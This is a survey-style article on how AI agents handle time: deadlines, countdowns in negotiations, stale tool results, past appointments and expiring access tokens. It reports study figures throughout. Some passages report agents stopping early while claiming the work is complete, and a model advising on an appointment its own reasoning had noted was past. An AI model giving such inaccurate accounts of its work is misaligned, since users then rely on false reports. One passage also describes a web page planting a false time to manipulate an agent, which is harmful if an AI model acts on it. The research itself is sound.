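Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, used 82% to 88% of every time limit, so its working time rose almost exactly in proportion to the limit. Differences between the tests may explain some of its apparent large improvement over Fable 5.1 in AgentTime. These tasks are all open-ended, the kind on which Fable 5.1 also did best, and they set a limit rather than asking the model to fill the time. The two GPT models worked right up to most limits and scored higher when time was short.

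The stated limit can change the result even if the agent never reaches it. When Cole and colleagues told Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours for the aircraft instead of four, its score rose by 14.3 points, although 38 of the 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. The agent had twelve test flights under either limit and used them up faster under the shorter one. A developer who states an early deadline as a safety margin may therefore get worse work. GLM-5.3, by contrast, worked for about 1.6 hours on the aircraft whether it had eight hours or sixteen, and scored the same.

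Somewhat older models often paid little attention to their time limits. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed 665 runs by seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on research and engineering tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours. In 66% of the runs, the agent stopped by itself, after using a median of 32% of its time. Agents checked the time in only 10% of all runs. Most of the agents that stopped said the work was complete, and they tended to stop just after a submission, whether or not it had improved their score.

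Zheng and colleagues found that agents often stopped too soon. The study compared the runs that stopped early with runs by the same model on the same task that had a similar score at that point but continued. The runs that continued gained another 4.8 points out of 100, on average, by the deadline. In a replay of the recorded runs, starting a new attempt whenever an agent quit and keeping the best result added 4.4 points within the original time budget. A harness can apply this rule with an ordinary timer, so the agent doesn't need to know how much time is left.

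## Behaviour under a running countdown

A timer that restarts an agent is enough when extra attempts can only improve the result, but in a negotiation the agent itself has to act differently as the deadline approaches. It can turn down a decent offer and ask for more with four minutes left, but it should probably accept that offer with twenty seconds left, because the other side may not have time to make another.

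### Negotiating a job offer against the clock

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of the same model negotiate a job contract, one as the hiring manager and the other as the candidate. They had to settle seven issues, and each had a private table showing the points it would get for every outcome. A salary of $30,000, the lowest available, gave the manager 4,800 points and the candidate none. Other issues left room for a trade. With ten days of vacation, the candidate gained 4,000 points and the manager gave up only 1,200. With the earliest starting date, the manager gained 4,000 and the candidate gave up 1,200. Each side also had a fallback, another applicant or another job, worth 4,500 points.

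The pair had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate. To imitate speech, the simulation deducted time for every message at 150 words a minute, and the agents' instructions explained this. In the control condition, the agents learned the total time at the start but got no updates. In the time-aware condition, each message from the other side also began with the time left, such as "(137 seconds left)". The main tests used the version of GPT-5.1 that powered ChatGPT in November 2025, with 100 negotiations for each time limit and condition.

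| Time limit | Deals when agents knew only the total | Deals when agents saw the time left |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0% | 8% |
| 300 seconds | 1% | 33% |
| 360 seconds | 11% | 56% |
| All | 4% | 32% |

The countdown hardly changed the offers. In both conditions, the last offer was worth about 19,500 points to the two sides together, more than twice the 9,000 they would get from their fallbacks. But when the agents could see the time left, the odds that they would accept an offer of a given value were 6.4 times higher.

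### The same negotiation with a limit on turns

When Sehgal and colleagues limited the number of messages instead of the time, the same model reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations, whether the limit was five messages or nine. In the timed control condition, the pairs exchanged 6.7 messages on average and nearly always failed to agree. The message-limited results show that the model can make a deal in that many messages, so the timed pairs probably failed because they misjudged when to stop bargaining.

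The models could have worked out how much time was left. They only had to estimate the number of words in a short conversation that they could see in full, and divide by the speaking rate in their instructions. An average message in the control condition had 93 words, which take 37 seconds to speak. Five such messages take 186 of the 240 seconds, leaving at most 54, enough for one more message.

However, a turn limit makes the task easier in other ways. A long message uses no more of the limit than a short one, and the agents can easily tell which message is the last. The countdown might also have helped just by reminding the agents at every turn that a deadline existed. In May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues tried two changes to the control condition. One repeated the total time at every turn. The other instructed the agents to estimate the elapsed and remaining time from the word count before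 each move.

| Change to the control condition | Model | Deals without the change | Deals with the change | Deals with a countdown instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total time repeated | GPT-4.1 | 40.0% | 47.3% | 68.0% |
| Total time repeated | GPT-5.1 (ChatGPT version) | 2.3% | 6.7% | 23.0% |
| Total time repeated | GPT-5 mini | 19.0% | 16.3% | 28.0% |
| Agents estimate the time | GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
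| Agents estimate the time | GPT-5.1 (ChatGPT version) | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| Agents estimate the time | GPT-5 mini | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

Repeating the total helped two of the models a little, so forgetting the deadline explains only a small part of the gap. Estimating the time helped GPT-5.1 more than the countdown did. GPT-5.1 could apparently keep track of the time well enough, but didn't do so, or didn't act on it, until it was instructed to. Estimating the time didn't help GPT-5 mini, possibly because the prescribed formula counts only the words in the messages and leaves out the time the model spent writing about 1,500 tokens of reasoning per message.

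The benefit of a countdown also varied across the ten model configurations in the original study, and only five of the differences were statistically significant. Qwen3-8B without reasoning closed about 31% of deals in both conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed almost none in either, so the test can't show whether it tracks time. GPT-5 spent so long reasoning that it had time for only two or three messages per negotiation. All of these models date from 2025.

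### Hurrying and allocating time

In another version, Sehgal and colleagues replaced the countdown with a fixed reminder at every turn that the deadline was approaching and that the agent should "act with urgency". The reminder did not include the time left, yet GPT-5.1 closed more deals with it than with the countdown.

This makes it less likely that tracking time was the only difficulty. An agent that reads "40 seconds left" still has to infer that time is short and that it should therefore accept, whereas the reminder to be urgent makes that step unnecessary.

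The urgency reminder is the same in the first message as in the last, so an agent that responds only to the word "urgent" hurries by about the same amount however much time it has. An agent that allocates its effort by the remaining time bargains early and settles as the deadline approaches. The number of closed deals doesn't distinguish between them, because an agent that accepts the first offer would get a perfect score. A better test would give the same reminder to agents with plenty of time and measure how many points they gave away.

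### Text length as a clock

To allocate its time without a countdown, a model needs another way to estimate how much has passed. The token-time hypothesis is that it uses the amount of text. Wang and colleagues tested this in 2025 in three experiments with open models. In the first, they showed six models 300 pairs of chatbot answers of very different lengths and asked which had taken longer to generate at a constant speed. The models were right in 67% to 92% of cases, and in 93% to 100% when the prompt included the token counts. They then added invented timestamps showing that the longer answer had taken less time. The correct response was to trust the timestamps. The two reasoning models did so 94% and 99% of the time, but the other four did so only 13% to 49% of the time.

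This experiment shows that models correctly associate longer texts with longer writing times, but the question was about two finished texts, so the result doesn't show that a model detects time passing during its own work.

The second experiment tested how models respond to urgency by asking each of 2,017 questions twice, once normally and once with a plea such as "Every second counts right now!!!" The pleas shortened answers by 10.6% on average for commonsense questions, 8.4% for school mathematics and 5.5% for difficult science questions. Accuracy barely changed on the easier sets and rose by 0.2 to 4.1 points on the science questions.

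The time saved was small. QwQ-32B, one of the reasoning models, cut its average science answer from 6,847 tokens to 6,332. At 50 tokens a second, that would cut the user's wait from 137 seconds to 127. Wang and colleagues also point out that the models may have shortened their answers because words like "quick" and "brief" are closely associated in the training text. None of the pleas included a time limit, so the models had no set amount of time to allocate.

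The third experiment, BombRush, did have a countdown. An agent has 300 seconds to find a hidden bomb on a grid of 64 squares. It sees the remaining time at every step, and each token it writes uses some of that time. Llama 3.3 70B and QwQ-32B wrote less per step as the time ran down. When they searched for a treasure with no time limit, they wrote about the same amount at each step, so the countdown probably caused the change.

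That is the best evidence in the study for adjusting to remaining time, but the pressure was mild, since successful runs ended with an average of 53% to 64% of the time unused. All four models in this experiment also wrote more per step, on average, with the countdown than without it. In a harder version, where the bomb moves, the agents ran out of time in 10% to 30% of runs. In the standard version, 64% of Llama's reasoning referred to time pressure, but only 2% referred to saving time by writing less.

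### Fast and slow tools

Text length is a much worse measure of elapsed time for agents that use tools, because they spend part of their time waiting. A short piece of reasoning can start a program that runs for an hour. *Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets budgets in wall-clock time, which includes writing and waiting.

Suppose a small model needs 2 seconds to choose a move in a text adventure game, a large model needs 8, and both have 600 seconds. If the game responds instantly, the small model gets 300 moves and the large one 75. If each move takes another 50 seconds to run, the small model gets about 11 moves and the large one about 10, so the quality of each move matters more than the speed of choosing it.

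Ma and colleagues found this pattern when they ran six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on four such games. With no delay and 50 to 120 seconds to play, the 8-billion-parameter model scored higher than the 14- and 32-billion ones on one game. With a delay of about 50 seconds per move, the largest model did best on all four. The three smallest models did worse than the larger ones at every delay, so speed made up for only a limited loss of ability.

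One model can make a similar adjustment by thinking longer before each call when its tools are slow. Ma and colleagues tested whether models adjust their reasoning to a time limit by giving them exam questions, a timer tool and limits of 0.75 to 3 times the time a model normally took. The Qwen models reasoned for only slightly longer when they had more time. At the tightest limit, GPT-5.1 finished 34% of the MATH benchmark problems in time and used the timer on 8%. DeepSeek-V3.2 used the timer on every problem but still finished only a third of the harder AIME competition problems in time.

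### Training models to finish on time

Ma and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B in two stages. It first learned from examples in which a larger model used a timer to solve problems within various limits. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model tried problems itself and received a reward that depended on its finishing time t and the limit T:

- 0 if t > T
- f if it was on time but wrong
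- f + r + λ sin(πt / 2T) if it was on time and right.

Here f is a small fixed reward for a properly formatted answer on time, r is the reward for a correct answer, and λ sets the size of a bonus for using the available time. A correct answer at half the limit earns 71% of the bonus, and one at 90% of the limit earns 99%, so the model gains little by risking the last few seconds.

| Qwen3-8B at 0.75 times its usual time | AIME problems finished in time | GPQA science questions finished in time | MATH problems finished in time |
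|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% |
| After the examples | 46.7% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| After the examples and ordinary reinforcement learning | 33.3% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
| After the examples and the time-based reward | 53.3% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the examples. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers regardless of time, undid much of it. This may help explain why reasoning models are often late, since their developers usually train them that way. The trained model also scored much higher on the four games, but it had trained on all four, so those scores are weak evidence of a general skill.

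The bonus rewards using more time, but a user with a deadline may still prefer an early answer. In one published example, though, the trained model had 5.31 seconds for a geometry problem, checked the timer twice and answered after 1.36 seconds. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) recommends tightening time limits gradually during training so that the model can adapt what it learned under looser ones.

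### Warning before the budget runs out

An agent that can't finish in time can still be useful if it warns the user early enough to make other arrangements. Lin and colleagues' BAGEN study, which found that models underestimate how much they still need, also tested whether models recognize that they will fail. A model could declare the task impossible instead of predicting a range for how much more it would need. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if a harness had stopped each run the first time the model declared the task impossible.

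| Model | Failed runs stopped early | Tokens saved on failed runs | Wrong "impossible" answers during successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 58% | 64% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 50% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46% | 39% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 28% | 2.2% |

This rule would have lowered success rates by only 1.6 to 4.2 points. The savings look surprisingly large given that the models usually kept predicting success until late in a failed run. They are probably this large because the rule acts on a single prediction of "impossible", even if the model would have reversed that prediction a step later.

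A user with a deadline might prefer that an agent warn them rather than stop, since a false warning does less harm than an abandoned task. But these models gave forecasts only because they were asked for one at every step, so the study didn't test whether an agent in the middle of a task would raise the problem unprompted.

Training helped with the simpler part of the problem, predicting whether a task would be finished. After learning from examples, a model with 7 billion parameters could tell whether it would finish a box-pushing puzzle about 90% of the time, up from 25.5%. After further training, the cost ranges it estimated contained the true value in only 47% of cases. Lin and colleagues also tested trained models on a different task, where they kept only 17% to 36% of their reward, so the models had mostly learned the costs of one kind of work.

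### Showing the time left

The simplest remedy is for the harness to write the remaining time into every message. This helps most when time is tight but sufficient. When Sehgal and colleagues stopped deducting speaking time from the limit, the countdown raised GPT-5.1's deal rate from 1% to 84% with 30 seconds to negotiate. With 15 seconds, the rate was at most 3% with or without the countdown, and with two minutes or more, the agents nearly always reached a deal even without it. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) similarly reports that agents changed their strategies and got better results when they could see how many tool calls they had left.

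*GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on a video game in which one player sees a bomb with a running countdown and the other has the instructions for defusing it. No model defused even an entry-level bomb in real time, while nine out of ten human pairs did. The models also struggled when they had a single puzzle and unlimited time, so time pressure was only part of the problem.

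Even a model that knows how much time is left may not work out what it can still do. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on whether to accept a laboratory sample, reject it or continue working on it. The prompt gave the cutoff and how long each action would take, and in the 1,200 cases of one test, no further work could be finished in time. Without thinking first, Haiku often asked to continue when it should have accepted the sample, and this mistake accounted for 71% of the value it lost through poor decisions. Thinking reduced the loss from this mistake by more than three-quarters.

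Thinking also takes time, which is a problem if the answer is due within seconds. But comparing an action's duration with the time left is a simple calculation, so the harness can do it and remove the options that no longer fit. The model then doesn't have to notice that its time is up.

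## Noticing that information, plans and access tokens have expired

A harness can remove expired options only if it has their expiry times, and nothing in an ordinary conversation marks these. Suppose the traveller's assistant looked up hotel rates on Wednesday. On Friday the conversation still contains those rates, which may have changed; a note to "book tomorrow", which meant Thursday; and a payment link that stopped working an hour after the hotel issued it.

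The link expires at an exact time, and the note expired at the end of Thursday. A room rate has no fixed expiry time, so the agent has to judge how quickly rates tend to change.

### Deciding whether to look something up again

Cheng and colleagues tested that judgment with TicToc, a set of 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios. In each conversation, an agent has already used a tool when the user asks something that depends on the result. The agent can answer from that result or call the tool again. Each conversation comes in three versions, which differ only in how much time passes before the last question. The typical gaps depend on how fast the information changes.

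| Information changes | Example | Short gap | Medium gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | Airline baggage rules | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| At a medium pace | Hotel rooms and rates | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Fast | Stock market orders | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

An agent can't do well with gaps like these just by recognizing the subject, because the same question about a stock comes three seconds after the last lookup in one version and three hours after it in another.

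At least five people judged each version on a scale from 0 (answer directly) to 3 (call the tool). Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 versions with an average rating below 0.5 or above 2.5 and dropped the other 46%. People find the remaining cases easy, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain a model's low score on them.

The score, called the normalized alignment rate, averages how often an agent makes a lookup when people preferred one and how often it skips a lookup when they thought it unneeded. An agent that guesses would therefore score 50%.

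None of the 18 models scored above 65%, even with a timestamp on every message. Without timestamps, the best scored just over 55%. When the harness also gave the elapsed time, most models didn't improve, and the others gained at most 4 points. So subtracting timestamps was not the main difficulty.

Timestamps made most models call tools more often, whether or not people would have done so. The models seem to have treated the timestamps partly as a general reason for caution. They also made more calls in longer conversations, even when Cheng and colleagues compared conversations with similar time gaps. This suggests that they use the number of messages to estimate how much time has passed. That estimate is unreliable, because thirteen messages can take five minutes and four can span a month.

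The written reasoning of the Qwen3 models helps explain the low scores. Fewer than 4% of the reasoning texts contained a timestamp, and only 9% to 16% contained any word about time, such as "date" or "hour". These models can compare two times when prompted to, but here they rarely did so on their own. The smallest models also sometimes acted against their own conclusions. In a quarter of all cases, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reasoned that it should answer directly but then called a tool, which accounted for 61% of its unneeded calls. Models with 8 billion or more parameters did this in about 2% of cases.

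### Prompting and training for staleness

Cheng and colleagues first added a short note to the system prompt reminding the agent that its environment might change and that it should be aware of elapsed time. This had almost no effect. A longer prompt, with example rules for when to check again after different lengths of time, clearly helped OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini but did little for most others.

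Training worked much better. Cheng and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which shows a model pairs of responses and makes the preferred one in each pair more likely. They trained five open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 50 of the scenarios, and all five improved greatly when tested on the other 26.

The test covered subjects the models had not seen before, so they didn't just memorize which facts change quickly. However, the test scenarios used the same conversation patterns and ranges of time gaps as the training scenarios. A model could have learned to usually answer after a few seconds or minutes and look again after several months, without learning much about how fast hotel rates change. A test with gaps of forty minutes or two weeks would show how much of the improvement remains.

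Since looking up a room rate again takes only about a second, a developer may reasonably have the agent do so before every purchase, even if that lowers its score. Repeating a call is less safe when the tool changes something. In some TicToc conversations, the user repeats a request that has already succeeded, as if they had forgotten, and an agent that calls the tool again could book a second room.

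### Planning for an appointment that has passed

Expired plans should be easier to notice, because a plan has a date. In an example from Su and colleagues, a user talks to an assistant on 1 March 2026 about a health check at 9:00 on 6 May. The record includes notes on fasting and which documents to bring, and an earlier plan to rest tonight and continue tomorrow. If the user returns on 5 May and asks how to arrange the evening, the assistant should help them prepare, but if they ask on 5 June, it should treat the appointment as past and leave open whether they attended.

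Su and colleagues kept the conversation fixed and set a simulated clock to 15 days or 1 day before an event, such as a visa interview or driving test, or to 30 or 120 days after it. They collected 940 answers on up to 19 kinds of event from five models, including two from DeepSeek and two from the Qwen family. The models learned the time in five ways.

| Condition | What the agent receives | Answers after the date that treated the event as upcoming |
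|---|---|---|
| Natural | A clock tool it can call | 73 of 124 (59%) |
| Delivered | The current date in the user's request | 32 of 132 (24%) |
| Forced | A completed clock reading, placed in the record | 48 of 188 (26%) |
| Relation | Today's date, the event's date, and whether that date has passed | 0 of 189 |
| User-reference | A request to answer as of a named date | 0 of 69 |

The four models that show their reasoning usually checked the time when they needed it, calling the clock in 157 of 168 answers when the request contained no date and in only 30 of 168 when it did. But in the natural condition, 42 of the 92 answers that followed a clock reading still treated the past event as upcoming. Each of the four models answered at least 69 of 70 direct questions about the same dates correctly, so they could do the date arithmetic.

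Su and colleagues compared the same model's answers about the same event and date, with and without the relation stated. Stating it reduced the number of answers that treated the event as upcoming from 73 of 123 to 0.

### Noting the date without using it

Su and colleagues examined 346 answers given after the event in which the model had the current time, either from the clock or from the harness. In 342 of them, the model noted in its reasoning that the date had passed. Even so, 120 of the 346 answers treated the event as upcoming, and in 116 of those the model had already noted that it was over.

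In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash checked the clock on 5 June and reasoned that 6 May was a month earlier, but it then advised the user to write down the details of the 6 May appointment, check their name and ID number, and go to bed early to try again the next day.

The five models behaved very differently. The table shows how often each treated a past event as upcoming.

| Model | Clock tool | Date in request | Clock reading in record | Relation stated |
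|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 84% | 44% | 71% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 85% | 63% | 55% | 0% |
| hy3 | 19% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| qwen3-vl-plus | 96% | 7% | 0% | 0% |

With only a clock tool, qwen3-vl-plus and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did about equally badly, but for different reasons. Qwen3-vl-plus almost never called the clock, though it nearly always answered correctly once it had the date. DeepSeek-V4-Flash called the clock in 27 of 28 cases but usually ignored the result. A date line in the prompt is therefore a good remedy for qwen3-vl-plus but only a partial one for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never made the mistake.

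Su and colleagues conclude that working out the relation between the two dates is the main bottleneck. Their own figures don't fit this well, since the models had already worked it out in 99% of the reasoning texts. Stating the relation gave the models no new information. It probably helped because the relation then appeared among the facts they were given for the answer, whereas a remark early in the reasoning is easy to overlook.

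Su and colleagues suggest three mechanisms but did not test any of them. The model may take words such as "tonight" in the old notes to mean the new evening. It may use the checklist because it is there and offers a way to give concrete help. Or it may call the clock as a routine first step with little connection to the answer that follows. In support of the first mechanism, they cite a rise in errors in the forced condition from 18 of 93 after 30 days to 30 of 93 after 120 days, but it isn't obvious why a model would misread the old words more often after four months than after one.

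The design probably makes the error more common than it would be elsewhere. Every record contained a plan for "tonight", and the user always asked about tonight, so the models could copy the plan as their answer. The conversations were also synthetic and in Chinese, and none of the models tested came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. When Su and colleagues repeated 48 of the cases, only 35 gave the same result every time.

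Even with the relation stated, an assistant could give bad advice of another kind, such as congratulating someone on an interview they missed. Of the 189 answers in that condition, 102 contained words associated with completing the event, although nothing in the record showed that the user had gone. The word search also counted cautious phrases, such as "if you have already had the check-up", so fewer than 102 answers assumed that the event took place.

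Models also overlook current information that is unrelated to time. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, studied conversations in which a fact changes and both versions remain in the text. Models sometimes gave the old value even though the researchers could recover the new one from the model's internal activity. In two model families, they traced this error to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, which favored the old values. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports 55 hard cases in which an agent retrieved the latest value, and the agent acted on it in 30 of them. In both studies the model has older and newer text to choose between, whereas in the health-check example the record never changes, so the cause may be different.

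A test's scoring can hide this problem. *TIME* (2026) includes 77 short timestamped dialogues in which a model should notice that time has passed. According to Su and colleagues, a model gets credit for showing this awareness in either its reasoning or its reply. Under that rule, the 116 answers in which the model noted the date and then ignored it could have passed.

### Plans overtaken by news

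A plan that was right when it was made can also become wrong before its date arrives. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that chooses a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40 the electricity company announces that from 19:50 it will shut down the substation that supplies the restaurant's district.

Checking the restaurant more carefully at 13:05 would not have helped. If a fact changes at a constant rate λ, the probability that it still holds after a time t is

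P = e^(−λt).

Suppose there is a 1% chance each hour that something closes the restaurant. Dinner is 7 hours and 25 minutes away, so even information that is up to date now has only a 93% chance of still being right at 20:30. Only news that arrives after the decision can raise that figure. The constant rate is a simplification, since restaurants are more likely to close at some hours than at others.

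Merimi and colleagues tested this with invented decisions and news. Shortly before each plan became final, the model read its earlier decision and any news the system had passed on, then either kept the plan or switched to an alternative. When decisive news reached them, models switched in 91% to 100% of cases.

That result looks much better than the health-check results, but the task was different. The model had to choose explicitly between keeping and changing the plan, so it couldn't overlook the decision. In Su and colleagues' study, users asked an open question about the evening, and the model had to notice for itself that an old plan needed reconsidering.

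Most of the remaining errors concerned when a change took effect. A power cut that ends at 17:00 doesn't affect dinner at 20:30, so an agent that cancels the dinner because of an earlier warning gives up a good plan. Qwen3-235B and Ministral 8B abandoned every plan whose related disruption would end before the plan began. Qwen3-8B abandoned 94% of plans whose disruption would begin only after the plan was over. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept all the plans in such cases. In another test, GPT-6.1 Sol made the right choice in all 75 decisions, even when it received every news item published in the meantime, about 128 per decision.

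### Links and tokens with a lifetime

Computer systems set expiry times far more strictly than people do. An access token is a string of characters that a service issues so that a program can act for a user, often for a limited time. A presigned link works similarly, giving whoever holds it access to a file until it expires. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRACTBENCH*, tested whether agents use such items correctly. If a service issues an item at time t with a lifetime τ, the agent must use it within the window

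[t, t + τ).

The round bracket means the end point doesn't count. A link issued at 12:00:00 with a lifetime of ten seconds works at 12:00:09 but not at 12:00:10.

In one task, an agent receives three download links at once, which expire after 10, 30 and 60 seconds. Each download takes 8 seconds, and the agent can do only one at a time. If it starts with the 60-second link and continues with the 30-second one, it reaches the 10-second link after 16 seconds, six seconds after that link expired.

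| Order of lifetimes | First download starts | Second starts | Third starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 30, 10 seconds | 0 s | 8 s | 16 s | The 10-second link has expired |
| 10, 30, 60 seconds | 0 s | 8 s | 16 s | All three work |

The agent only has to sort the links by lifetime, but it has to do so before the first download. If a link expires before the agent uses it, the agent can't download that file unless the service issues another link.

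ContractBench has 33 tasks, and each of 38 models attempted every task three times. It runs on a simulated clock, so the time an agent spends thinking doesn't count against a link's lifetime. In real use, if an agent spent ten seconds working out the best order, the first link would expire before the agent started.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score, 77.8%. The table also shows results for two tasks that depend mainly on expiry (downloading from presigned links and renewing a token) and for one that requires the agent to wait until a service will accept more requests.

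| Model | All tasks | Expiry tasks, runs passed | Waiting task, runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 6 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 48.5% | 1 of 6 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.7% | 6 of 6 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.7% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.5% | 3 of 6 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 70.7% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 3 |

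The score fell by 22 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 and then rose by 26 with GPT-5.2, although the three models differ only in what OpenAI did after pre-training. A developer who moved an agent from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 would therefore have seen it let more links expire. GPT-5.2 handled both expiry tasks but never passed the waiting task. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures on that task to models retrying too aggressively and using up the allowance. Those models acted too early, whereas using an expired link means acting too late. A model can avoid one of these errors and still make the other.

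All of these models have successors by now, and the results should be read as a warning about upgrades more than as a ranking.

### Expired or corrupted

A service can also reject a link that hasn't expired. Presigned links contain a signature that covers their exact text, so changing a single character makes them invalid. In one ContractBench task, the link includes a 256-character string, but the agent's tool accepts only 200 characters. If the agent passes the link on directly, the tool cuts off the end and the service rejects it. Requesting a new link fixes the problem when a link has expired, but it doesn't help here because the tool will cut off the new link too.

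The 77.8% score therefore reflects more than noticing expiry, because 24 of the 33 tasks require an agent both to respect time limits and to copy data exactly. One task that no model passed requires repeating an 8,192-character link from earlier in the conversation, which has nothing to do with time. Much of GPT-5.1's decline also came from incorrect data. The benchmark classified 21 of its 51 failures as wrong values and another four as altered tokens.

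Expiry was more prominent among the failures of the best models. Using something after it had expired was the most common type of failure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, although both passed the two simple expiry tasks every time. Opus 4.6 failed seven tasks in all three runs and almost no others. Most of those seven involve complicated procedures, such as coordinating several services or sharing a lock with other programs. These models seem able to keep track of when something expires if that is the main difficulty, but seem to lose track of it when it is one of many.

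Telling an agent what it did wrong didn't help much with expiry. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 retry 42 failed runs, including nine in which something had expired. It succeeded in two of those nine without a hint and in two with a correct hint. Across all 42 runs, it succeeded in six without a hint and in eight with a correct one. These numbers are too small to show much, but they give no reason to expect that an "expired" error message will be enough for an agent to recover.

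Some tokens last too long. The traveller might let an assistant read their work email to watch for the employer's approval. Once the room is booked, the assistant no longer needs to read the email, but its token may keep working for months. No service will reject it, so a test that checks for rejected requests can't detect the problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, found almost no work on retiring a token when the permission behind it lapses.

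### Letting code check the expiry time

When something has a known expiry time, ordinary code can compare that time with the clock. The harness can then act on the result directly or give it to the model as a plain statement, as in Su and colleagues' relation condition. Wang and colleagues recommend that services state lifetimes in a form programs can read, and that software around the agent enforce waiting periods. They also suggest keeping long links on a server and giving the model a short label for each, which would keep the links from being corrupted but not from expiring. They didn't test these measures.

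The code needs an expiry time to compare, and stored information often lacks one. Agents commonly save successful tool calls for reuse. *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory* (2026) points out that such an entry's validity "is settled once, at the moment it is written". The entry has no expiry time. A harness could record a date with every booking and a lifetime with every token. For an appointment, it could also state that the outcome is unknown. This might make the model less likely to assume without evidence that the user attended, though Su and colleagues did not try it.

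This method works less well for information without a fixed expiry time. Telling a model that an appointment had passed made the error disappear, but in TicToc, telling it that two hours had passed since a lookup barely helped. Knowing that an appointment has passed almost settles what to do, whereas a model that knows two hours have passed must still judge whether a hotel rate is likely to have changed. A developer could set a rule for each tool, such as treating room rates as stale after ten minutes, and the harness could then label a rate as out of date. The developer would still have to judge how quickly rates change, but only once, in advance, and could err on the side of checking.

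### A hidden time signal

Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoState*, tried supplying the time without writing it in the text at all. They fed the number of elapsed seconds directly into the internal activity of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. A fixed formula first turns the seconds, τ, into 31 numbers. Thirty of these are sines and cosines of τ divided by 15 constants, which range from two seconds to a week, and the last is log(1 + τ). At 35 points in the network, the model's internal state h then becomes

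h′ = h + α(γh + β),

where γ and β depend on the 31 numbers and α controls the strength of the effect. The value of α starts at zero, so before training the signal changes nothing. Training adjusts these values and a small set of added weights, about 0.3% of the total, while the original model stays fixed.

Each task describes a situation, and the model chooses one of four actions. For example, if a saved result is valid for L seconds, the model should reuse it when τ < L and refresh it otherwise. If a deadline is D seconds after the starting point and the work takes R seconds, the model should report that the deadline can no longer be met once D − τ < R. Some tasks combine several such rules in a fixed order of priority.

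| How the model received the time | Correct actions |
|---|---|
| Trained with the hidden signal | 93.1% |
| Same model, signal set to zero | 55.1% |
| Same model, signal taken from another task | 33.2% |
| Trained with the elapsed time written in the text | 98.9% |
| Untrained, elapsed time written in the text | 37.4% |
| Untrained, no time given | 37.3% |

The model clearly used the hidden signal, because when it received the time from another task, it usually chose the action that would have been right for that wrong time. But a model trained on written times was more accurate than the one given the hidden signal. The last two rows also show that writing the time in the text made almost no difference to this small model before it learned to use written times.

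The signal has the advantage that text in the conversation can't alter it. A web page could give a false time, for instance to convince an agent that an offer is about to end. When the time in the text contradicted the hidden time, the model chose the action that fitted the hidden time in 91% of cases. However, it would follow a faulty system clock just as closely, and it had no way to report that the two times disagreed.

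The skill also didn't carry over reliably to new kinds of rule. The model scored only 50.7% on tasks about when a usage quota resets, a rule it had seen in training only in combination with others. Siavoshian and colleagues recommend ordinary code for simple expiry checks, and a program containing the rules gets every task right. A hidden signal would make more sense for decisions that depend on elapsed time but can't be written down as rules, such as whether a hotel rate is still worth quoting. ChronoState contains no such tasks.

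### Keeping a list of open plans

A clock or an expiry date would not have revealed the power cut. Merimi and colleagues propose a ledger, a stored list of decisions that the agent has made but not yet carried out. When the model makes a decision, it also writes three to eight "watch conditions", events that would spoil the plan, such as a power failure at the substation that supplies the restaurant. A search program compares each new item of news with the list and passes the best matches to the model, so the model doesn't have to read everything.

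In the hardest version of the test, half of the plans needed changing, and some of the decisive news mentioned only something the plan depended on indirectly. Searching with the original request and the facts about the chosen option found 62% of the decisive news, and adding the watch conditions raised this to 92%. Searching with all the background information found all of it but also returned 89 misleading items, compared with 20 for the watch conditions.

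| System | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| No later news | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Search with the decision only | 78.9% | 60.2% |
| Search with watch conditions added | 91.4% | 64.1% |
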